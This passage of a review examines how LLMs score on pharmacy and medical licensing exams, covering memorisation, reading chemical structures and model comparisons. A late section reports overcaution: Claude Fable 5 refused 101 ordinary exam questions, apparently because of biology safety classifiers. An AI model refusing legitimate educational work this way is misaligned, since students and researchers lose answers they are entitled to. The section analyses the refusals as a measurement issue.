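To test whether the models fail at reasoning, researchers could also split each case into its parts. For the levofloxacin case, they would ask the model separately which drugs work against *P. aeruginosa*, whether piperacillin is a penicillin, what the patient's estimated kidney function is, and how often to give levofloxacin at 25.5 mL/min. If the model got every part right but the whole case wrong, it would have failed to combine the facts. If it got the dosing interval wrong, the problem would be a missing fact.

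### Does a right answer show reasoning?

A model can also reach the right answer without working through the case, because one option may look familiar or the other three may look odd.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues at Stanford University tested this in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). They took 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the changed questions, and the study kept the 68 in which this new option was the right answer. Six LLMs answered the original and changed versions of these questions, with instructions to reason step by step.

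*Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* (Dolan, 2025) describes one of the cases. A newborn has an inward-turning foot, which usually corrects itself, so the original answer is "Reassurance". The altered version replaces that option with "None of the other answers", so a model has to reject all the remaining options to answer correctly.

All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama 3.3 70B from 55 to 29. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash each lost between 18 and 25 correct answers, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about how many each model lost. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which lost the fewest, were the two reasoning models in the group.

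Bedi and colleagues are too strict in arguing that a model that truly reasoned would do equally well on both versions because the medicine is the same. A student can answer the original question by finding the best of four options, but answering the altered one means deciding that every remaining option is bad enough to reject. In the levofloxacin case, a student who saw no 48-hour option might settle for the 24-hour dose as the closest to correct. Good students would probably lose marks on such questions too, but Bedi and colleagues had no human group for comparison.

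The sample was also small, and the researchers ran the test in March and April 2025 on models that companies have since replaced. DeepSeek-R1 still got 84% of the altered questions right, so "fail spectacularly" hardly describes it. It couldn't have reached that score purely by remembering the original answers, because they were no longer on the list. The other models' scores fell a lot, which suggests that their original scores depended heavily on seeing the expected answer.

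Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options entirely. Twelve models, most of them released in 2025 or 2026, answered 2,576 questions in their own words, and another LLM compared the answers with the key. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without them, and every model lost at least 24 percentage points.

Part of that fall comes from the questions themselves. One asks for "the true statement" about a type of milk tooth, which nobody could identify without seeing the statements. Others have several good answers. Without options, a model might treat the woman with the kidney infection with a reduced dose of ceftazidime, which works against *P. aeruginosa* and seldom causes a reaction in people allergic to penicillin. That would be reasonable, but it would be marked wrong if the key listed only levofloxacin. So the models probably know more than the 50.9% score suggests,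 although 82.3% overstates what they can produce without options to choose from.

### Questions the model has seen before

An LLM's training data may also include the exam question. Developers train a model to predict the next token in a vast amount of text by adjusting its internal settings to make the correct token more likely. If the text includes an exam question followed by its answer, these adjustments make that answer more likely after that question. Copies on several websites strengthen the effect. The model may then answer correctly without being able to solve a slightly different question.

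A small change to the case can show whether a model memorised the answer. If the woman's creatinine were 0.8 instead of 2.0, her estimated kidney function would be about 64 mL/min and the right interval would be 24 hours. A model that had only memorised the original answer would still choose 48 hours.

Some memorisation is useful, since pharmacists also have to know guidelines by heart. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) distinguishes this kind from harmful memorisation, such as a model trained on medical question sets reproducing answer options that researchers have removed. Memorisation also increased with model size, so a small model like ChatGPT-4o-mini may be less prone to it.

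Two recent studies suggest that prior exposure to questions raises scores only slightly. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only a question's four answer options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The best model reconstructed 26.8% of the questions. On average, models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the others. If familiarity caused that whole difference, it would add about two percentage points to the best model's score. The true effect could be smaller, because easy questions are also easier to reconstruct, or larger, because a model may have seen a question it can't reconstruct.

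Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues compared 50 questions from a published review book with 50 they had written and kept private until the test. The models scored 98.4% on the published questions and 97.0% on the new ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because both scores were so close to 100%, prior exposure to the published questions could have helped only slightly.

Course exams that a school keeps to itself are less likely than published question banks to be in a model's training data, because they are unlikely to be on the public web. For this reason, *Artificial intelligence in medical education* treats a South Korean medical school's final exam as material that ChatGPT had not seen in training. Private exams can still overlap with training data, because students share old exams online and teachers borrow from commercial question banks. Tran and colleagues based their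 questions on commercial review materials. They turned off the setting that lets OpenAI train on users' conversations because they planned to give the same questions to a later model.

If the 227 questions in the November study came from private course exams, seeing them in training probably added little to ChatGPT-4o-mini's score of 91.2%. The exam dates would help settle this, because OpenAI gives October 2023 as the end of the model's training data, and a question first written in 2024 can't have been in it.

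## Chemical structures and other images

When an exam question includes an image, a model has to interpret it before recalling or applying anything. Misreading the image can lead to a wrong answer even if the reasoning is otherwise sound. Models seem to have the most trouble with drawings of molecules.

### How a model handles a picture

OpenAI has not published the design of GPT-4o mini, but openly available models mostly work in a similar way. *ChemVLR* (2026), which presents a model for chemistry, names their three main parts: an image encoder, a projector and a language model.

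The software first cuts the picture into small squares called patches. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with patches 16 pixels wide, gives 32 rows of 32, or 1,024 patches. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so a patch starts as 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The encoder turns these into a new list of numbers, adds the patch's position, and then repeatedly adjusts each list using the lists of the other patches. Through these adjustments, the encoder can represent a patch that contains only a short black line as part of a ring.

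The projector converts the lists into the form the language model uses for text tokens. The language model then processes the patches and the words of the question as one sequence.

A small error in reading a chemical structure can turn one molecule into another, whereas a photograph of a dog still shows a dog if a few patches are blurred. Chemists draw bonds as thin lines and leave most carbon atoms unlabelled, so the reader has to infer a carbon wherever lines meet or end. The drawings of levofloxacin and ofloxacin can differ by a single wedge-shaped bond, which marks levofloxacin as just one of the two mirror-image forms in ofloxacin. According to *MolSight* (2026), existing models that accept images are poor at representing which atoms are next to each other.

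Extra training can help models read chemical structures. *ChemVLR* found that open models often misread molecules, so it trained the encoder and projector on about 500,000 chemical images with matching text. It left the language model unchanged at this stage because the problem was in reading the images.

### Penicillin or cephalosporin?

Penicillins and cephalosporins both contain a beta-lactam ring that shares a side with a second ring, which includes one sulfur atom. The second ring has five atoms in penicillins, and six atoms and a double bond in cephalosporins.

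Suppose an exam shows the structure of cefalexin, a cephalosporin, without its name. It asks which of four bacteria the drug is useless against: *Enterococcus faecalis*, *Streptococcus pyogenes*, *Streptococcus agalactiae*, or a strain of *Staphylococcus aureus* that makes penicillinase, a beta-lactamase that destroys many penicillins. The model has to do three things:

1. Read the atoms and bonds: find the square ring, count the corners of the ring next to it and spot the sulfur.
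2. Name the group: a beta-lactam joined to this six-membered ring is a cephalosporin.
3. Link the group to what the drug does: *E. faecalis* is naturally resistant to cephalosporins, so it is the answer.

Cefalexin has the same side chain as ampicillin, which is a penicillin. If the model counts five corners instead of six, most of the rest of the drawing fits ampicillin. It would then choose *S. aureus*, which would be correct for ampicillin, because penicillinase destroys ampicillin, while ampicillin usually works against *E. faecalis*.

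The model could also fail at a later step. It might describe both rings correctly but call the drug a penicillin, or recognise a cephalosporin but not know about *E. faecalis*. Researchers can often identify the mistake if they ask for an explanation, but not if the model gives only the letter of its answer.

Chemists can also write a structure as a line of text in a notation called SMILES. Letters stand for atoms, an equals sign for a double bond, and matching digits for atoms that join to close a ring. The core of a penicillin, `O=C1CC2SCCN12`, differs by two characters from the core of a cephalosporin, `O=C1CC2SCC=CN12`.

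### How well models read structures

Researchers often test structure reading by having a model convert a drawing into SMILES. In *MolRecBench-Wild* (2026), a test built from real-world drawings, GPT-4o got 7.9% right, GPT-5 19.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 30.1%. MolScribe, a program made only for this task, got 41.1%. ChemVLM and ChemDFM-X scored only 4.8% and 9.8%, despite their chemical training.

*ChemVA* (2026) reports much higher recognition scores on diagrams of chemical reactions, 68% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 45% for GPT-4o, so the results depend heavily on the drawings and the scoring. The paper attributes the recognition errors to the image encoders. Its system marks the functional groups (the reactive parts of a molecule) for the language model, which raised recognition to 92% with every model tested. Llama 4's total score rose from 39% to 61%. This suggests that some of the language models'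 wrong answers came from misreading the drawings rather than from a lack of chemistry knowledge.

Newer models still have this problem. *RxnExBench* (2026) tests how well models extract chemical reactions from scientific papers. About three quarters of the errors involved a wrong molecular structure, and for Claude Opus 4.6 the share was 85%.

Exam questions require less than transcribing a whole structure. A model can answer the cefalexin question if it recognises the two rings, even if it gets the side chain wrong. *JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on licensing exams for eleven Japanese health professions. On the pharmacist exams, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 93.0% of the questions with images, even though it had failed to transcribe most of the drawings in *MolRecBench-Wild*. Not all of those questions showed molecules, and the model could have answered some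 from the text alone.

### Stains and tables

Clinical microbiology also uses images such as Gram stains. Purple spheres in clusters suggest staphylococci, purple spheres in chains suggest streptococci, and pink rods suggest bacteria such as *Escherichia coli*. A model has to identify the colour, shape and arrangement correctly. If it mistakes pink rods for purple ones, it may choose vancomycin, which does not work against *E. coli*.

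A susceptibility table lists antibiotics with the lowest concentration of each that stops the bacterium from growing. The model has to find the right row and column in the image, then interpret the number. For *E. coli* in a bladder infection, a table might give 1 mg/L for ciprofloxacin and 16 mg/L for nitrofurantoin. By US standards, this strain is resistant to ciprofloxacin despite the lower number, and susceptible to nitrofurantoin, which the kidneys concentrate in the urine. An examiner could type the same table as text so that the model wouldn't have to read a picture, but it would still have to interpret the numbers.

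Murakami, Matsuzawa and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Cloud-Hosted Large Vision-Language Models on the Japanese National Examination*, gave six models 800 questions from Japan's exam for clinical laboratory technicians, 130 of which had images. On questions with photographs, which included pictures of tissue and instruments, GPT-5 scored 85% and GPT-4o mini scored 48%. On questions with graphs, they scored 83% and 24%. Only five questions had tables. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got all five right, and GPT-4o mini got two.

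Clinical microbiology had relatively few images in this exam, and GPT-5 scored about 95% in the subject with or without them, so the subject is not difficult for every model. The November result could reflect weaker models, harder questions or more images.

### The Japanese pharmacist exam

*Performance Evaluation of 18 Generative AI Models (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity)* (Sato, Ogasawara and Sakurai, 2025) gives the most detailed breakdown of a pharmacy exam by type of image. The researchers gave 18 models the 345 questions of Japan's pharmacist licensing exam of February 2022, in Japanese. Each question has five options, one or two of which are correct. The researchers entered the words as text and uploaded the diagrams where the service allowed it. They added no instructions and asked each question once. They tested GPT-4 in November 2023 and the other 17 models between May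 and December 2024.

Scores ranged from 38.8% for GPT-3.5 to 87.2% for Perplexity Pro. The pass mark was 62.9%, and the average human candidate got 68.2%. The table gives the number of correct answers for the leading model of each service and for GPT-4o mini. The categories overlap because graphs and structures also count as diagrams, and calculation questions may or may not include a diagram.

| | Text only (284) | All diagrams (61) | Graphs (16) | Chemical structures (19) | Calculations (18) |
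|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o1 | 260 | 39 | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 246 | 42 | 9 | 10 | 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 250 | 47 | 11 | 11 | 16 |
| Perplexity Pro | 264 | 37 | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 215 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The four leading models averaged 90% on text, 68% on diagrams and 51% on chemical structures. There were only 19 structure questions, so the differences between the four models on them could easily be due to chance, but all four did far worse on structures than on text.

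If no question contained both a graph and a structure, 26 diagram questions had neither. The four models averaged 86% on these, almost as high as on text questions. Nearly all of the gap between text and diagram questions therefore comes from graphs and structures, and "image questions" may be too broad a category to be very useful.

Sato and colleagues suggest two reasons why the models had trouble with chemical structures. Pharmacists are the only health professionals who need them, so there may be less material online for models to learn from, and structures are harder to read than tables or graphs. The second reason fits the results of the transcription tests. The first is less convincing because chemists also publish many structures, though perhaps rarely with an explanation of how each part affects a patient.

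The leading models did significantly better than three from early 2024, and diagram questions were significantly harder than text questions. The gap between text and diagrams shrank from 32 percentage points to 22, but the researchers found no sign that the newer models had improved more on diagrams than on text (p = 0.53). This is because their analysis compared odds (right answers divided by wrong ones), which rose by a similar factor on both kinds of question. The odds were 3.8 times as high on text as on diagrams for the early models, and 4.2 times as high for the newer ones.

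The four leading models also differed in which questions they missed. Sato and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here *P<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement between pairs of models and *P<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.334, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no more than chance. The researchers call this agreement moderate in the abstract, although it would be only fair on the usual scale. If they counted each answer as right or wrong, two models agreed on about 84% of the questions, compared with 76% by chance. The models did not all miss the same questions, so a student who compares two models' answers would catch some of the mistakes.

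### Could ChatGPT-4o-mini see the pictures?

Sato and colleagues list GPT-4o mini as unable to accept images when they tested it in July 2024, and they marked all 61 diagram questions wrong, so its zeros in the table don't measure how well it reads images. It scored 215, about two questions short of the pass mark. It got 76% on the text-only questions.

Murakami and colleagues did send the model images, using OpenAI's programming interface instead of the chat website and the version dated 18 July 2024. On the 130 image questions, it averaged 42.6% correct with the images and 24.1% without them over three runs. So the model could use images, but whether users could upload them depended on how they accessed it.

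The researchers in the November study could have used either route, and the name "ChatGPT-4o-mini" doesn't show which. The model made only 20 mistakes, which limits how many image questions the exam can have had. If the researchers marked every image question wrong, as Sato and colleagues did, there were at most 20. If the model answered without the pictures and did as badly as it did without them in the laboratory exam, there were at most 26. If it had the pictures and was as accurate as it was with them in the laboratory exam, there were at most 34. The pharmacy questions may have been easier, which would allow for more, but a model this weak at images could hardly have come first in an exam with a large share of image questions.

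### Image questions in newer exams

The gap between text and images remains in several newer studies, although for some models it is small. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* compares 203 image questions with 590 others from Japan's medical licensing exam:

| | With images | Without images | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1% | 97.6% | not significant |
| GPT-5 | 93.6% | 97.3% | 0.016 |
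| Claude Opus 4.1 | 92.6% | 97.3% | 0.03 |
| Grok-4 | 91.1% | 97.1% | below 0.001 |

Gemini got only five more image questions right than GPT-5, and the study found no significant difference between the two on these questions. Grok-4 was the only model Gemini significantly outperformed on them, so the results don't show that only Gemini can read medical images. One common error was confusing left and right on X-rays and CT scans, which by convention show the patient's left side on the right.

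High scores on these questions may also be weak evidence that a model can read images. Xun and colleagues gave models the same questions with and without the pictures. On Japan's medical exam, removing the pictures lowered the commercial models' accuracy by only 5.7 percentage points, since the case description often reveals the diagnosis. On the exam for public health nurses, removing them lowered accuracy by 39.8 points.

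On the pharmacist exams in the same study, the gap between text and image scores varied widely by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 96.9% on text questions to 93.0% on questions with images, GPT-5 from 96.1% to 90.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 90.5% to 57.7%. These models all did fairly well on the text questions, so an overall score near 90% is a poor guide to how well a model answers questions with images.

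Radiology questions were harder. Bakhsh and Ageely (2026), in *Enhancing medical education with AI*, wrote 60 text questions and 60 image questions for fourth-year medical students and gave them to seven models in August and September 2025. Average accuracy was 95.2% on text and 64.5% on images. Claude 4 did best on both, with 98% and 75%. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers entered the text questions ten at a time and the image questions singly, but that can hardly explain the 31-point gap. Radiology students have to find the abnormality in the scan, so these questions probably gave fewer hints in words than the licensing questions did.

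### Chemistry or pictures?

The low accuracy in medicinal chemistry in the November study may reflect weak knowledge of chemistry or, since the categories overlap, only trouble with drawings. The Japanese pharmacist exam shows how large this overlap can be. *The Potential of GPT-4 as a Support Tool for Pharmacists*, which covers the same 2022 exam, reports that GPT-4 could not yet read diagrams and could answer only one of the five basic chemistry questions. Sato and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1-preview, which could not accept images, got 95% of the text questions right but only six of the 20 chemistry questions, most likely because about two thirds of the chemistry questions had diagrams. The four leading models averaged 51% in chemistry, the same as on chemical structures, and 96% in pharmacology.

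A cross-tabulation is the simplest way to separate the two explanations. The researchers would divide the questions by subject and by whether they contain an image, and calculate the accuracy in each of the four groups. Here are two invented results for ChatGPT-4o-mini, each with 207 correct answers:

| | If images are the problem | If chemistry is the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry, with image | 12 of 18 (67%) | 12 of 18 (67%) |
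| Medicinal chemistry, text only | 11 of 12 (92%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Other subjects, with image | 8 of 12 (67%) | 11 of 12 (92%) |
| Other subjects, text only | 176 of 185 (95%) | 176 of 185 (95%) |

In both columns, the model does significantly worse in medicinal chemistry than in other subjects, and significantly worse on image questions than on text questions. The two middle rows help distinguish between the explanations, but each contains only 12 questions, so one model's answers would be weak evidence. In the first column, even the difference between 67% and 92% within medicinal chemistry could be due to chance (p = 0.19).

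A regression can use the answers of all five models at once. It estimates the probability *p* of a correct answer from the features of the question:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + bI + cM + dIM$$

*I* is 1 if the question has an image, *M* is 1 if it is about medicinal chemistry, and each is 0 otherwise. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. The coefficient *b* is the effect of an image outside medicinal chemistry, and *c* is the effect of medicinal chemistry when there is no image. If images account for all of the difficulty, *b* is clearly negative and *c* is close to zero. The last term, the interaction, lets drawings of molecules be harder or easier than other pictures. The researchers could add a similar term for higher-order questions, and they would have to account for all five models having answered the same questions.

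Bakhsh and Ageely fitted a regression of this kind, with "knowledge" and "skills" questions in place of the two subject groups. For knowledge questions, the image coefficient was −4.93, so an image divided the odds of a correct answer by about 138. The interaction was +3.27, so the coefficient for skills questions was only −1.66 and an image divided the odds by about five. The estimate of 138 is very uncertain (plausible values run from about 19 to 1,000), partly because the models made few mistakes on text questions. Still, a single average for all image questions would have hidden a large difference between the two groups.

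Neither method can rule out that examiners put drawings into questions that are harder for other reasons. To rule that out, the researchers would need to ask the same question in several forms, for example the cefalexin question with the drawing, with the SMILES text and with the drug's name. A model that succeeds with the SMILES text but fails with the drawing has trouble seeing the structure. One that succeeds only with the name can't work out the drug from its structure in either form, and one that fails even with the name doesn't know which bacteria cefalexin kills.

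## How the result compares with newer and older models

GPT-4o mini was more than two years old when News-Medical reported the study in November 2026. The strongest public models are now Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI and Gemini 4 from Google, and the study's scores don't measure their performance. Yesil names only GPT-4o mini among the five models tested, but it would hardly have come first against models this strong.

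### Why a new study can describe an old model

A study of this kind takes months even when nothing goes wrong. The researchers have to collect the questions, settle the answer key and often get an ethics committee's approval. With five models and 227 questions, they have at least 1,135 answers to record. Then they analyse the results, write the paper and send it to a journal, whose reviewers usually ask for changes. If the journal rejects the paper, the researchers have to submit it to another one and repeat much of the wait.

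Preparation alone can take months. In *Artificial intelligence in medical education*, the South Korean students took their exam in August 2023, and a professor checked the questions in January 2024. The time from testing to publication varies. *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026) appeared three months after the test. *Testing the knowledge of artificial intelligence chatbots in pharmacology* (Granat, Paź and Mirowska-Guzel, 2025) appeared eleven months after testing, when its earliest answers were almost two years old.

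OpenAI replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 mini on the ChatGPT website in May 2025. If the November study used the website, the model's answers were at least 18 months old when the news appeared. The study could also have used the model after May 2025 through OpenAI's programming interface.

### Infectious disease questions in early 2025

Older tests on infectious disease produced much lower scores. *Evaluating AI performance in infectious disease education* (Alzarea, Ishaqui and colleagues, 2025) tested five chatbots on 160 questions from a 2020 textbook of case studies. Each of the 20 cases gives a patient's history, examination and test results, followed by seven to ten questions. The chatbots answered the questions twice, 24 hours apart, in February and March 2025. The table gives the number of correct answers.

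| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 105 | 93 |
| Perplexity AI | 101 | 100 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 97 | 97 |
| Meta AI | 96 | 97 |
| Google Gemini | 94 | 93 |

ChatGPT 3.5 led the first round with 65.6% but tied for last a day later. Its first-round leads were not statistically significant (p-values from 0.24 to 0.72). It led Perplexity by four questions in the first round, a larger lead than ChatGPT-4o-mini had in the November study.

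Alzarea and colleagues call Copilot the most stable of the five because its total stayed the same, but its results on individual cases changed a lot. It went from three right answers out of eight to seven on sore throats, and from six out of ten to three on an infection of the spine. The case results imply that at least 25 of its 160 answers switched between right and wrong. They add up to 98 right answers in the second round, although the reported total is 97.

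All five chatbots did worse on treatment than on symptoms. ChatGPT answered 13 of 17 symptom questions correctly (76%), but 36 of 63 treatment questions (57%). On endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining, every chatbot got two of nine questions right in both rounds. They may all have lacked the same information, but such a uniform result could also mean that some of the textbook's answers were out of date or debatable.

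If Alzarea and colleagues used the ChatGPT website, the "ChatGPT 3.5" that scored 65.6% may have been GPT-4o mini, the same model that scored 91.2% in the November study. OpenAI replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o mini on the website in July 2024, and Sato and colleagues list GPT-3.5 as deprecated by January 2025, although it was still available through the programming interface.

### The same questions a year apart

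Granat and colleagues, at the Medical University of Warsaw, measured change more directly by asking the same questions twice. They had 60 questions written for third-year medical students, 30 on antifungal drugs and 30 on drugs that lower cholesterol and other blood fats. Six chatbots answered them in August 2023 and again in August 2024. These are the totals out of 60:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
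| Microsoft Copilot (formerly Bing Chat) | 47 | 56 |
| You.com | 50 | 53 |
| Perplexity | 42 | 51 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 42 | 50 |
| Character.ai | 43 | 45 |
| Google Gemini (formerly Bard) | 52 | 43 |

The average rose from 46 to about 50, but the rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.124). With only six chatbots, one large fall is enough to prevent significance. Nearly all of the gain came from the questions on blood fats. On antifungals, the six chatbots' combined score rose only from 134 to 137 right answers out of 180, because Gemini dropped from 26 to 19 while most of the others improved.

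Granat and colleagues suggest that a major update in February 2024 may have made Gemini worse, possibly through "model collapse", which can occur when developers train a model on text written by other models. They have no direct evidence of this. Google had changed both the chatbot's name and its underlying model, and the new model may simply have been worse at these questions. Chance may also explain some of the change, since each chatbot answered the questions only once a year.

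The rise from 42 to 50 for "ChatGPT-3.5" may reflect a different model, because the second test took place a month after OpenAI switched to GPT-4o mini. The result of Alzarea and colleagues has the same problem.

All these chatbots are now obsolete, but in 2023 even the weakest scored higher than the students. In an earlier study, 66 third-year students averaged about 33 out of 60 on the same questions.

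### The Japanese exam in 2026

The strongest evidence of progress comes from Japan's 2022 pharmacist licensing exam, on which GPT-4o mini scored 62.3% and the best model of 2024 scored 87.2%. In *Near-Saturation Accuracy and Safety-Driven Refusals of Frontier Generative Artificial Intelligence Models*, Sato, Ogasawara and Sakurai (2026) used the same method to test four newer models on the same 345 questions in June 2026. They posted the results as a preprint that month, before peer review.

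OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 342 questions right (99.1%), Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash got 339 (98.3%), and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 got 334 (96.8%). The fourth model, Claude Fable 5, refused many of the questions.

GPT-5.5 made only three mistakes, so it got at least 16 of the 19 questions with drawings of chemical structures right. The four leading models of 2024 got between 7 and 11 of them right.

Some of the improvement could be due to memorisation, because Japan's health ministry publishes the questions and answers. The 2024 models' training data could also have included them, so memorisation would explain the improvement only if newer models were trained on more copies or memorised them better.

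With scores this high, the exam can no longer rank the best models. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash are three questions apart, which can't be statistically significant in a single run. GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.8 by eight questions, and the p-value from McNemar's test could be anywhere from 0.008 to 0.057, depending on how many of GPT-5.5's three mistakes Opus 4.8 also made. All four models now have successors, so even these scores are no longer current.

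### When a model refuses to answer

Claude Fable 5 gave no answer to 101 of the 345 questions. Of the 244 it answered, it got 241 right. Its accuracy therefore depends on how researchers count the refusals:

$$\text{Overall accuracy} = \frac{\text{right answers}}{\text{all questions}} = \frac{241}{345} = 69.9\%$$

$$\text{Conditional accuracy} = \frac{\text{right answers}}{\text{questions answered}} = \frac{241}{244} = 98.8\%$$

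Overall accuracy is the better guide for a student who wants an answer to every question. Conditional accuracy shows how far to trust the answers the model does give. Neither shows what Fable 5 would have scored if it had answered every question, which could be anywhere from 69.9% (if every extra answer were wrong) to 99.1% (if every extra answer were right).

Refusing the hardest questions can also inflate a model's conditional accuracy, but that probably didn't happen here, because Fable 5's refusals followed the subject. It refused 18 of the 20 biology questions and 29 of the 40 in pharmacology, but none of the 95 on pharmacy practice. The other three models did very well on the full exam, so the refused questions can't have been especially hard for them. A direct check would compare the models' scores on the 244 questions that Fable 5 answered.

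The refusals probably came from safety classifiers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes these as smaller AI systems that detect when a user asks for a restricted biology task or when the model produces something harmful. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a news report from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic released the same model under a second name, Claude Mythos 5, without the restrictions on biology and chemistry. Access to Mythos 5 is limited, but its answers to the 101 refused questions would show whether Fable 5 had the knowledge to answer them.

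Infectious disease is a difficult subject for such a classifier because much of the knowledge can help people either treat a disease or spread one. A pharmacy student may have to know which antibiotic to give someone who has inhaled anthrax spores, how a bacterial toxin causes paralysis, or which mutation makes a bacterium resistant to a drug. Questions like these share many words with the requests that worry safety teams, and an exam question rarely shows that a student is asking it.

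Dangerous requests are also rare, so even an accurate classifier will mostly stop harmless ones. Suppose ten in a million biology requests are dangerous, and a classifier catches all ten but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would block about 10,000 harmless requests to stop those ten. A company that fears a catastrophe may accept that many false alarms.

Sato, Ogasawara and Sakurai couldn't inspect the classifiers, so their explanation is an inference. It's also unclear why Fable 5 gave no answer at all. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes safeguards that automatically pass certain biology and chemistry requests to a less capable model. If a model as good as Opus 4.8 had received the refused questions, it would probably have answered nearly all of them correctly. Perhaps the service the researchers used didn't pass them on.

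Researchers handle refusals differently. Granat and colleagues planned to include ChatRTX, an Nvidia chatbot that runs on the user's own computer, but left it out because it declined all questions about drugs and medical treatment. It would have scored zero under the rule used for Fable 5's overall accuracy.

Refusals could have lowered some scores in the November study too, particularly in clinical microbiology. ChatGPT-4o-mini can't have refused often, because only 20 of its answers were marked wrong. The researchers should still report how many of each model's wrong answers were refusals, because a student can't tell from a low score whether the model answered incorrectly or a safety rule stopped it from answering.

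### Do later versions still refuse?

Anthropic relaxed the rules within two months, reducing biology blocks by about 85% in August to cut false alarms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Fable 5 still doesn't handle dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 5 now answers instead.

If the 85% reduction applied evenly to the Japanese exam, Fable 5 would refuse about 15 questions instead of 101. With the same accuracy on the questions it answered, its overall score would be about 94%. But the 85% comes from the company's own count of blocks, not from pharmacy exams, and the remaining restrictions cover subjects that pharmacists study. A question about how an antiviral works may still be more likely to trigger a classifier than one about blood pressure.

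Fable 5.1 followed in September. IntuitionLabs, an AI consultancy for the drug industry, links its release to a verification programme for life scientists and to 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, though this is probably the August reduction and not a further one. It is uncertain whether Fable 5.2 still refuses ordinary pharmacy questions. Researchers could find out for the Japanese exam by running its 345 questions again, but they would need to record which model wrote each answer. Otherwise they could credit Fable with answers from Opus.

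### A Chinese exam with a different winner

Huang and colleagues tested five models on 480 text-only questions from China's 2024 pharmacist licensing exam. The researchers entered each question in a new conversation on 8 and 9 April 2026 and told the models to give only the letter of the answer.

| | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi 2.6 | 430 | 89.6% |
| Doubao 2.0 | 427 | 89.0% |
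| DeepSeek V3.2 | 419 | 87.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 374 | 77.9% |
| ChatGPT 5.4 | 348 | 72.5% |

All five models reached the 60% pass mark. The top three, all Chinese, did not differ significantly from one another, but each did significantly better than ChatGPT and Qwen, which is also Chinese.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the Chinese models may have learned from more Chinese pharmaceutical texts. That could explain ChatGPT's 66% on drug regulation, where the answers depend on Chinese law. It is less convincing for the basic science exam paper, where ChatGPT scored 67% and all four Chinese models scored between 88% and 90%. That paper covers medicinal chemistry, pharmacology and how manufacturers make and test medicines, and most of this science is the same everywhere.

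The test conditions may have put ChatGPT at a disadvantage. The researchers had to reach it through a VPN, which routes the connection through another country, and they acknowledge that this may have affected which version they got. Telling ChatGPT to give only a letter may also have hurt its performance, because on its default settings it did little reasoning before answering.

The four Chinese models averaged 89% in basic science, their second-best subject, but ChatGPT's score pulled the overall average down to 84%. Huang and colleagues also conclude from that lower average that LLMs are relatively weak on complex chemical structures and drug mechanisms. Since the exam had no drawings, the Chinese models' result instead fits the idea that models have more trouble reading structures than understanding chemistry.

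The models also did well on patient cases, averaging 90%, compared with 89% on ordinary single-answer questions. They did worst on questions with several correct options, averaging 69%. These questions gave no credit for an incomplete answer. With five options, at least two of them correct, there are 26 possible answers, so a random guess has a 1 in 26 chance of being right. There were only 40 patient cases and 40 questions with several correct options, so the averages for these two types are rough.

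### Why scores on different exams don't line up

A ranking based on these studies would be misleading. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024 that scored 91.2%, would rank above two models from 2026, Kimi 2.6 (89.6%) and ChatGPT 5.4 (72.5%). OpenAI's models would also appear to have improved from 72.5% in April 2026 to 99.1% in June, when the researchers in Japan tested GPT-5.5.

Exams differ in difficulty, language, local rules, the number of options and the share of questions with images. Researchers also differ in how they prompt the models, access them and treat refusals. These differences can have a large effect on a single model's score. For example, GPT-4o mini got 76% on the Japanese exam, even without the diagram questions, and 91.2% in the November study.

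Scores from different question sets are also hard to compare in other medical subjects. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* lists a score of 80.6% for GPT-4 on one set of radiology questions and 65.0% on the Japan Radiological Society's board exam. The review advises readers to compare percentages only within each study.

Comparisons on the same questions are more informative. In the study by Collins and colleagues, for example, Copilot's GPT-5 version outscored its GPT-4.1 version, which is reasonable evidence that the newer version was better at questions of that kind.

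Giving the November study's 227 questions to current models would allow the same comparison and take little time through a programming interface. ChatGPT-4o-mini missed only 20 questions, so a newer model could gain at most 8.8 percentage points. If the answer key is wrong on a few of those 20, the best models may all score within two or three questions of each other, and the exam would be too easy to rank them.

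## From exam answers to treatment decisions

As described earlier, Yesil treats the models' 10% error rate on the exam as a forecast of mistakes in patients' treatment.

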